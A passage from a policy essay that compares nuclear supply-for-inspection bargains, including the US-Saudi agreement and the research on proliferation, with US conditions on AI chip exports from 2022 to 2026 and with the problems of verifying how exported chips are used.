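Several analysts would accept an agreement but not necessarily this one. Menton agrees with supporters that a standard met by two of 26 partners is a poor yardstick, and would rather compare the Saudi text with ordinary 123 agreements. She wants Congress to find out which sites are covered, what the Saudis have promised to buy and who pays for the extra inspections. She also thinks the arrangement may be hard to repeat, because Washington might not trust a bilateral agreement in a country with several foreign suppliers. That would limit the precedent, though other governments could still cite it. During Joe Biden's presidency, Brookings's *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* argued for seeking the benefits of cooperation without raising the risk of proliferation. Its *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) also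 favours approval with lower risks. According to ZNetwork's *A Deal Without Safeguards*, former State Department official Robert Einhorn similarly told reporters that an agreement could revive American industry and keep Russia and China out, but could spread the means to make weapons unless it constrained enrichment.

### The review in Congress

As of early December 2026, the agreement was not in force. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review it, and longer recesses do not count, so the period runs well past the 90th calendar day. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, published on 3 December 2026, AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected the agreement to take effect later that month. It can do so without a vote in favour. To block it, both houses would have to pass a joint resolution of disapproval and, if Trump vetoed it, override the veto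 with two-thirds majorities.

Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced such a resolution on 15 October. They expected a Senate vote before 13 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13*. The resolution had little chance of winning majorities while Republicans controlled both houses. Democrats take over in January after winning the November elections, and the two senators have promised to keep trying to stop the agreement or add restrictions.

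A later Congress could still make American exports depend on an Additional Protocol, though Trump could veto such a law too. The agreement with China, signed in 1985, is a precedent. Congress made export licences conditional on the president certifying that China met certain non-proliferation conditions, and no president certified this until 1998.

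## What studies find about whether supply attracted states to inspection

The histories of India, Iran and Saudi Arabia show how particular bargains went, but not how typical they were. Political scientists have looked for patterns across all states, mostly in records from the 1950s to 2000. Supply could have had three separate effects: bringing states into safeguards, restraining those that had joined, and spreading the ability to build weapons. Evidence of one effect is not evidence of the others, because a state might join to get reactors, keep its promises for unrelated reasons, and meanwhile train engineers who could later build a bomb. Researchers have studied the spread of weapons most and the decision to join safeguards least.

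### Why a high joining rate says little

Suppose suppliers offer reactors to 100 states on condition that they accept inspectors. In terms of the joining test, let supply be worth 20 more than the outside option to every state, so that a state accepts if being checked costs it less than 20:

- Ninety states have no interest in weapons. Inspection takes up staff time worth 2 but reassures their neighbours, which is worth 5 to them, so the net cost is −3.
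- Two are undecided. Inspection would close off a weapons option, at a net cost of 15.
- Eight are determined to build a bomb, and inspection would cost them 60.

The offer of supply accounts for two of the 92 states that join. The other 90 would have joined anyway, because inspection leaves them better off even without a reactor.

Comparing members with non-members in this example also makes inspection look more effective than it is. Suppose the two undecided states would have started weapons programmes if they had stayed outside. Then none of the 92 members has a weapons programme and all eight non-members do. The comparison suggests that inspection cuts the rate from 100 percent to zero, but the bargain stopped only two programmes out of ten. Statisticians call this a selection problem because the states chose which group to be in, and their reasons for choosing also affected whether they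 would start a weapons programme.

Selection can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. If supply persuaded two states out of 100 to join, the joining rate would barely change and a study could easily miss the effect, even though those two would be a fifth of the states that wanted a bomb or might have wanted one.

Suppliers also choose which states to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) uses more than 2,000 bilateral agreements from 1950 to 2000 to examine why governments offer civil nuclear help. Strategic interests explained the pattern well, while norms and non-proliferation explained very little. This complicates every study of the effects of this help. If a supplier helps a state because the two share an enemy, that enemy may also be why the state later wants a bomb. A supplier that mainly wants an ally also has a reason to be lenient about inspection.

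### Who joined, and who pressed them

Almost every state has joined the NPT, so when a state joined is more informative than whether it did. *Leaders and Laggards* (Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, 2004) examines this timing. However, any study that treated delay as a sign of interest in weapons would misread Japan and the Euratom states, which were holding out for better inspection terms.

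Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that American leadership is central to whether states accept new nonproliferation commitments. In her account, the United States promotes each commitment, including the Additional Protocol, with persuasion, rewards and pressure, and states closely tied to the American-led order accept it sooner. This fits the rapid adoption of the protocol among American allies and the resistance in Egypt and Brazil. It does not show how much nuclear supply itself mattered, because a close partner of the United States usually gets military protection, trade and aid as well as reactor fuel. Protection also reduces a state's need for a bomb, so the state gives up less by accepting inspection.

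The protocol is especially hard to study statistically. Many states that have one have almost nothing to inspect, but a calculation that weights every state equally counts Vanuatu as much as Japan. Restricting the comparison to states with substantial nuclear industries would be more useful, but it would leave only a few dozen cases, many of them allies that made the decision together.

*The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) sums up earlier research on states that already have a weapons programme. Inducements such as foreign aid and cooperation agreements tend to be too weak to win meaningful concessions from them, and may put sensitive knowledge in the wrong hands. Threats and sanctions also usually fail, though they may discourage other states from starting a programme. These results apply to determined states like the eight in the example, which a reactor would never have satisfied, so they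 do not show that supply fails with undecided states.

### What dependence on supply did to buyers

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a nuclear power programme increases both deterrents in the compliance test, the chance of detection and the loss that follows. The loss grows because most power reactors need imported enriched fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common kind. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

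Taiwan and South Korea are the most useful cases, because both started weapons programmes before they began building power reactors, so inspection would have constrained them. Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy in the 1970s and was counting on reactors that ran on American fuel. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about the nuclear programme, most of them said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. If the account is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence, since the officials themselves gave supply as their reason, but Miller's source for the meeting is a master's thesis.

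The United States threatened to cut off South Korea's nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless South Korea dropped a planned reprocessing plant. South Korea had ratified the NPT in April 1975, while the Canadian sale was still unsettled, so supply may have helped bring it into the treaty as well as restrain it afterwards. Both South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

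The United States threatened both governments with much more than the loss of fuel. They depended on American military protection, and Miller says threats to withdraw that protection and foreign aid played a key part. Nobody can say what the fuel threat would have achieved alone. It might have done little against a state the United States was not defending.

Sweden's case developed more slowly. In the late 1940s the Swedish government designed its energy programme partly to prepare for weapons, with plutonium as a by-product of electricity. But its early power reactors relied on American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have gone against the spirit of its agreement with the United States. By 1963 officials in the energy programme had worked out that light-water reactors burning enriched uranium made more financial sense. Those reactors would produce plutonium less suited to bombs,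 and the United States would supply their fuel on condition of inspections. The American government kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage this choice.

Sweden therefore became dependent through a series of sensible engineering decisions, and no one ever offered it reactors in exchange for giving up the bomb. Of the cases in these studies, Sweden's comes closest to showing how supply can draw a state with a real interest in weapons into inspection. Cheap fuel had some of the same effect that an explicit condition would have had. Sweden also had other reasons for holding back, and Miller presents Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as easy cases for the theory because all four were allies or friends of the United States.

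Miller tests the chance of detection using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, collected by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 51.5 percent of the assessments of countries without power reactors, but in only 14.8 percent where a country had a reactor running or under construction. But they also overestimated the programme far more often when there were reactors, in 48.1 percent of assessments against 15.2 percent. The remaining assessments were correct, about 37 percent for countries with reactors and 33 percent for those without. By this measure, reactors made American analysts much more suspicious and hardly more accurate, although assessments of countries whose reactors were already running seem to have been better.

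Miller acknowledges that the sample is limited because governments decide which assessments to release and may prefer to keep their worst misses secret. The sample also cannot show what inspectors contributed, because a power programme brings inspectors along with foreign contractors whom a spy agency can recruit and large buildings that a satellite can photograph.

Detection did bring consequences more often when a state had reactors. Among states pursuing weapons between 1945 and 2000, those with a reactor running or under construction faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 8.9 percent for the others. The gap remains after Miller controls for whether the country was an ally or an adversary and for the tougher American laws after 1976. But the United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities, and both countries acquired nuclear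 weapons.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu address selection more directly in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a study of the NPT. They estimated how willing each state was to take on treaty commitments in general, then compared NPT members with similar states outside the treaty. Members were still less likely to pursue weapons. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Jeffrey Kaplow also concludes that the non-proliferation system has been more successful than its critics allow. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is the best statistical evidence that joining changed states' behaviour, rather than only attracting states that were never going to build a bomb. But it relies on estimating states' intentions, and a government can sign treaties readily in most fields and still want a bomb, as Iraq, Libya and North Korea all did while inside the NPT. The result also covers the treaty as a whole, so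 it cannot separate the effect of fear of losing supply from the effects of inspection, reassurance between neighbours or a growing norm against building nuclear weapons.

### Did supply spread the ability to build weapons?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) gives the most pessimistic answer. Using the same collection of civil nuclear agreements, it found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor increased the risk. Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) developed the argument, separated the agreements by type, and found that those for nuclear power were also associated with a higher likelihood of seeking weapons.

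*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) found a similar pattern in the IAEA's own aid. States that received the agency's technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. The finding may partly reflect what those states asked for, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to request help with fuel rather than with cancer treatment or crop research.

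The same objection applies to Fuhrmann's study. A state curious about weapons might seek out cooperation agreements before anyone can see that it has a weapons programme. The agreements are also a loose measure of what a buyer got, because they record only that two governments intended to cooperate. More than 20 countries in the data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2010 exchange in the journal *International Security*.

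*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) examines a much narrower kind of help, "sensitive" assistance, which means bomb designs or the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. It combines case histories with a statistical analysis of all states from 1945 to 2000, and finds that recipients of sensitive help were more likely to acquire weapons. Such help lets a state skip years of design work and learn from people who have already run the machines. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, for example, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working. Sensitive help can also save money and shorten the period in which other governments might intervene.

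The statistics rest on very few cases. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in those years, three after receiving sensitive help (Israel, China and Pakistan) and six without it. Kroenig supports the statistics by comparing Israel with Egypt. In 1958 Israel had little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor, but by 1967, after seven years of French help, it could assemble a weapon. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive technology, both refused, and it never built a bomb. The comparison is suggestive, but the two countries differed in many other ways.

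Selection is a serious problem here too. Kroenig found that suppliers are more likely to give sensitive help to a state that shares an enemy with them, and such a state is also more likely to want a bomb. But the problem weakens his finding that sensitive help makes proliferation more likely less than it weakens Fuhrmann's, because the help can be physically traced to the weapons program, as at Dimona. Without French help, Israel might have found another way to build a weapon, but it would almost certainly have taken longer.

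None of the three suppliers made international inspection a condition of its sensitive help. The cases show the effects of supplying enrichment and reprocessing technology without conditions, but there are too few inspected transfers to tell how much inspection would reduce the danger.

### Power reactors and the problem of rare events

Miller reaches a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary power programmes. The data cover 1954 to 2000, with one entry per country per year, about 6,200 in all. A country counts as pursuing weapons once it takes an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision. In any one year, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one. If reactors under construction are also counted, countries with reactors had the higher chance, at 0.51 percent compared with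 0.20 percent for the rest.

These percentages are less firm than they look because they rest on few weapons programmes. Multiplying each percentage by its number of entries gives one new programme against 14 for the first pair, and four against 11 for the second. One more programme in a country with a working reactor would have doubled the rate for that group and raised it above the rate for the other.

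Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, so Miller used logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no event while holding the others constant. Miller ran nine versions, using three measures of a nuclear power programme and different sets of other factors. Power programmes were associated with lower odds of seeking weapons in seven versions, but Miller could not statistically distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine. Among the versions that allowed for wealth and industry, the highest estimate was 40 percent higher odds for countries with a power programme, while having an industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven.

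There were only about 15 new weapons programmes to explain, so failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. An increase of 40 percent would matter if it were real. Miller accepts that the test is weak, but replies that a strong link should have produced large positive estimates, even if uncertain, and most were small and negative. That is a fair answer to the old fear that power stations routinely lead to bombs, though it does not establish that power stations are harmless.

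The histories of individual countries support Miller on the main point. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 states had power programmes and did not pursue weapons. Only five states began building a power reactor before they pursued weapons: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Work on Iran's reactor had stopped by the time its weapons effort began. Of the five, only Argentina had a power reactor running beforehand, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

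States that pursued nuclear weapons did not succeed much more often if they had a nuclear power programme. Four of the nine states with a programme got the bomb, as did three of the eight without one. This result depends heavily on North Korea, which Miller counts as having no power programme despite its two unfinished reactors. Counting North Korea as having one changes the success rates to 50 percent with a programme and about 29 percent without, so the comparison is weak evidence.

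Selection could also explain part of Miller's main result. A government set on a bomb may avoid a power programme because it would attract attention. Israel, North Korea and Syria all built secret reactors without having a power programme. If determined states stay away, the states that build power stations will have a good record whether or not the stations restrain them. Miller treats this avoidance as part of the argument, since it means that power programmes make poor cover. But it also means that suppliers should not expect a determined state to behave as Sweden did if they sell it a reactor.

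Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measure different things. Miller deliberately leaves out general cooperation and research reactors, such as CIRUS, and says that asking whether nuclear know-how of any kind helps a state get a bomb would be close to tautological. His findings are therefore somewhat reassuring about selling power stations under safeguards today, but they have very little bearing on the training and research reactors that suppliers provided under Atoms for Peace.

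### What happens when sellers compete or refuse

Most of these studies take the terms of supply as given. Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), asks what determines them. When many suppliers compete and no cartel restrains them, buyers can play one off against another, and sensitive technology spreads more easily. The great powers try to limit such sales, and Gheorghe argues that they are most successful when one of them dominates, as the United States did after the Cold War, and least successful when there are several and they are bitter rivals.

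The theory fits much of the record, from Argentina's refusal of the Canadian reactor in 1979 to Egypt's purchase from Russia. It also partly avoids the selection problem, because a buyer does not choose how many sellers there are. Its weakness is that there have been only a few arrangements of great powers since 1945. American dominance coincided with the domestic and regional changes that led Argentina, Brazil and South Africa to accept inspection, and there are too few other periods to separate these influences.

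Lisa Langdon Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) finds that supply controls slowed weapons programmes but also made states more self-reliant. That self-reliance lasts, and a supplier has little leverage over a country that can make its own fuel or centrifuges. Scott Kemp, whose work Miller draws on, argues that a country with fairly modest technical skills can build gas centrifuges on its own, and that most countries that did so went undetected at the time.

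The value of delay depends on what happens in the meantime. Miller notes that delay allows time for a new leader to take office, regional tensions to ease or a better offer to come from abroad. South Africa responded to the fuel cutoff by building a second enrichment plant, but the cutoff was still in force when a new president decided to give up the bombs.

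## How conditions came to be attached to AI chip exports, 2022 to 2026

American policy on AI chips started with a refusal to supply, as American nuclear policy had in 1946. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses AI chip exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. BIS wanted to keep this computing power out of Chinese weapons development and intelligence work. It reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial, so Chinese buyers could not get the chips by agreeing to inspections.

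Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip links, which put them just outside the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap with a new measure, total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The revision also required licences for exports to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

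### Two proposals to trade chips for oversight

Writers on AI policy soon suggested using the same controls to make an offer. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, proposed an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate the most advanced AI systems at home to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. They would also share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer countries, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them.

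A poorer member could choose among cash, training, subsidised use of AI models and computing capacity reserved for running them. In return it would enforce common safety standards and let international experts and other members check that it did. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware and software. O'Keefe thinks the threat is credible because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

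O'Keefe also worries that a member could take the chips and models and then leave, much as India kept CIRUS and its plutonium. Some of the proposed benefits would carry less of this risk, because a supplier can cut off access to a model that runs in its own data centre, as Russia could stop delivering fuel to Bushehr. A supplier cannot easily recover chips it has shipped, however. O'Keefe calls the comparison with highly enriched uranium imperfect, mainly because AI chips have far more harmless uses, and points out that nuclear inspection took decades to develop.

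Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, released more widely in 2025) turns the exchange into a stricter import rule. An International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a unique identity number for each chip and a registry of owners, then add records of each transfer and random audits, and then security features on the chips themselves. Finally, suppliers would tie exports to the agency's wider safeguards. Nuclear safeguards grew in a similar order, from counting supplied items to covering a state's whole programme.

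Belfield argues that chip suppliers have even more leverage than nuclear suppliers. Each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But Belfield accepts that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, meant that advanced AI no longer needed enormous concentrations of computing power.

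Both proposals would require more of the suppliers than the NPT does. The treaty does not oblige the nuclear powers to accept inspection, whereas the United States would have to regulate its own AI companies to take part in either scheme. That requirement would address India's 1956 complaint about rules written by countries that would not follow them, but it may also help explain why no government has adopted either scheme.

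### The Diffusion Rule as a bargain

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended chip licensing to the whole world and added controls on the weights of some advanced models, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. One summary, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, describes its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies willing to accept security measures. It sorted countries into three groups:

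- The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, faced no limit on quantity.
- China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusal.
- Most of the rest of the world fell in between. Each country could import up to 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Its government could double that by signing a technology security arrangement with the United States.

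The rule gave individual companies better terms than it gave their governments. A company in a middle-group country could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, or roughly 5,100 by the end of 2027, and could apply for a share of the national limit. If BIS approved it as a "validated end user", it could instead install up to about 320,000 in one country by then, outside the national limit. To qualify, it had to meet American standards for physical and computer security, limit its dependence on Chinese suppliers, report on its chips and agree to on-site reviews. Large cloud companies from the United States or the favoured countries could get a single approval for most of the world. They had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the favoured group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it.

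According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the final recipient in certain transactions within the favoured countries also had to promise not to pass the chips on, or rent out access to them, outside the group. If an order exceeded 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), BIS had to receive that promise before the first shipment.

The Diffusion Rule came closer to the nuclear bargain than any other US rule on chip exports, but its security terms resembled item-specific safeguards because they applied to a company and its data centres, not to the rest of the host country's AI industry.

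### Why the rule failed

Partner governments objected mainly to their place in the ranking. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, which left out Poland and Portugal even though both are NATO allies. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. A government in the middle group could raise its national limit, but the rule set out no steps for joining the top group. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, have a common condition that any state without nuclear weapons can meet by accepting comprehensive safeguards.

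Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle opposed the whole rule, warning that it would burden American firms and push customers towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft supported the security standards for data centres but wanted the new administration to remove the limits on quantity. Microsoft would have gained from keeping the standards because it was well placed to meet them, but its position still suggests that at least one big operator did not see verification itself as the problem.

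On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and American partners, and notes that BIS promised a replacement but had not settled what it would contain. The rule shows what a supplier was prepared to offer, but not whether buyers would have accepted, because no buyer ever had to decide whether 320,000 chips were worth the inspections.

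### The Gulf deals

Washington had already tried a more private bargain with G42, an Emirati AI company whose links with China worried American officials. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances.

Two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the announcement of a five-gigawatt data centre campus. G42 would build the campus, and American companies would operate data centres there. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. One year's imports would have been ten times the total that the Diffusion Rule's basic limit allowed the whole country through the end of 2027.

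The published conditions were brief. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, with strong protection against diversion, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. The investment promise does not help establish where a chip is or who uses it, and is closer to the clause in the 2026 Saudi nuclear agreement that steers orders to American companies.

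In November 2025, the same week that Trump and the Saudi crown prince announced their nuclear framework, the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements, which the announcement did not specify. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement is public and states what inspectors may do, but another government can learn little from the published outline of the Gulf deals about what it would have to accept to get the same treatment.

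In January 2026 Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the security of the chip supply chain. As members, they still need American licences for advanced chips, so the United States can change its terms each time they want more.

### Sales to China with conditions

The Trump administration also began to offer China limited, conditional access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for some chips with case-by-case review. It caps these chips at a TPP of 21,000 and limits how fast they can move data to and from memory. Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips, falls within these limits. The conditions include a cap on the volume sold to China and screening to block remote access by forbidden users.

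These conditions have barely been tested. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest reported quarter.

### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could usually rent one in a country such as Malaysia or Japan and use it remotely from China. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

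The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Under this rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. The bureau decides each application case by case.

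The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. A Japanese data centre that rented 500 H100s to a Chinese company would be below it, at 7.9 million TPP. Renting out 1,000 would exceed it, and so would renting out 500 at each of two sites that work as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and on how the rule adds sites together. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, because BIS does not consider them the same kind of threat.

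The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original purchase. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In 1978 Congress gave nuclear customers at least 18 months before requiring them to accept full-scope safeguards, and the requirement still led to years of dispute over Tarapur. Morrison Foerster already considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals open to challenge.

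The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion there. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The Commerce Department threatens further measures against countries that tolerate evasion, from import restrictions to a lower standing in the American export control system. Unlike the 1978 nuclear law, which tried to fix the penalty in advance, the department does not specify which measure would apply.

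Finally, the rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, which BIS says had "never been enforced". The removed parts include the control on model weights. BIS kept the provision that applies American controls worldwide to certain chips made abroad with American technology. Without it, foreign factories could supply chips that American exporters are barred from supplying.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the rule as closing a loophole. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, says the aim was to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

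### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would apply a condition to the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip product exported to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern.

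Under the bill, the Commerce Department could choose software or hardware features, such as timed messages that check a chip's location, or physical measures, such as periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. One suitable mechanism would be enough, so a chip would not necessarily have to report its own position. The department would have to use techniques that were feasible when the bill became law.

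Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, and says nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random or on short notice. The worry is reasonable, but most IAEA visits are routine, and seals and cameras cover the time between them. The March text does not require anything similar alongside an audit. Rehman also thinks a one-year deadline is too long, and suspects the industry got the shorter deadlines in an earlier version, from May 2025, extended.

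The Semiconductor Industry Association has argued that unproven features could undermine trust in American chips. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. That considerably weakens the claim that the features are unproven, especially as the bill asks only for feasible techniques. The concern about trust remains, since foreign customers may distrust a tracking system precisely because it works.

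On 30 November Nvidia announced its own tracking condition, under which neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. It gave no start date. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the company would apply the new remote-access rule worldwide and set up a national security team. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

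By early December the Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence bill, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed and lists the Chip Security Act among the bills. But congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so it was not certain that the Act would be included or what its deadlines would be. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House backing, had successfully lobbied to have another chip measure removed from the defence bill.

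The package would include two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. This would be a smaller version of Congress's power to review nuclear agreements. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give partner countries 150 days to align their controls.

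### What a buyer gains by being checked

A condition of supply rewards verification when buyers who accept it can get something that buyers who refuse cannot. The Diffusion Rule offered this openly, so a data centre company in Warsaw or Jakarta could have compared the cost of meeting the security standards with a published number of extra chips. The Gulf licences also give companies chips in return for security and reporting, but they came with promises of investment and closer political ties. If the investment mattered more than the monitoring, a poorer country could not get the same chips by offering stricter inspection.

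The November 2026 rule mostly restricts exports. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia is exempt from the new licence requirement if the exporter reports the sale, but a Malaysian-owned one has to apply even if its security is better, and no published standard of monitoring would guarantee it a licence. Malaysia was put on the list even though it has required a permit to send American AI chips abroad since July 2025. BIS could turn case-by-case review into a bargain by stating what kind of monitoring would earn approval.

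The effect of the Chip Security Act would depend on the buyer. A German company can already import advanced chips freely, so tracking would add a burden without giving it anything new, much as the 1978 nuclear law required existing customers to accept more inspection for the same fuel. A Malaysian or Brazilian company might gain if BIS treated tracked chips as a smaller risk and approved more of them. Supporters of the bill hope for this, but requiring chips to have tracking does not oblige BIS to license their export.

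Nvidia offers a more direct reward for accepting checks. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join its monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This gives honest operators a commercial reason to take part, but Nvidia both decides who qualifies and makes its money from selling the chips.

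## Where AI accelerators differ from nuclear material and equipment

American conditions on AI chip exports work only if someone can check that buyers comply. Chips are easier to check than uranium in some ways and much harder in others. They also give the supplier a different kind of leverage over the buyer after the sale.

### What a computation leaves behind

Nuclear work contaminates the place where it happens, which is how inspectors found enriched uranium in a workshop that Iran had refitted. Computation leaves no such residue. Once an operator has deleted the logs and copied the finished model elsewhere, an inspector cannot tell whether a chip was used to train a forbidden model or to recommend videos.

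Inspectors could monitor electricity use instead, because training a large model draws a high, steady load. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and considers power monitoring usable today for spotting large clusters of chips. But a climate simulation can draw a similar load, and nobody has published how often power data would raise false alarms. Software that also analyses network traffic and processor activity does better, recognising AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests on ten kinds of AI model. Those results assume a cooperative operator, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against one who disguises the work.

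A permitted training run and a forbidden one consist of the same multiplications and differ only in the customer, the data or the purpose, so even a perfect workload classifier would not settle most disputes over a chip agreement. This weakens any bargain that depends on how the buyer uses the chips.

A secret data centre with a hundred thousand H100s would probably be easier to find than a secret enrichment plant. With their servers and cooling, the chips need well over 100 megawatts, and infrared sensors can pick up the heat. A centrifuge plant uses far less power and can fit inside a mountain, as at Fordow. But inspectors who found the data centre would still not know what it was computing, and a developer can spread training over several smaller sites.

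### Counting chips

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in liquid or powder form because inspectors can count them exactly, so an inventory of chips should have no gap.

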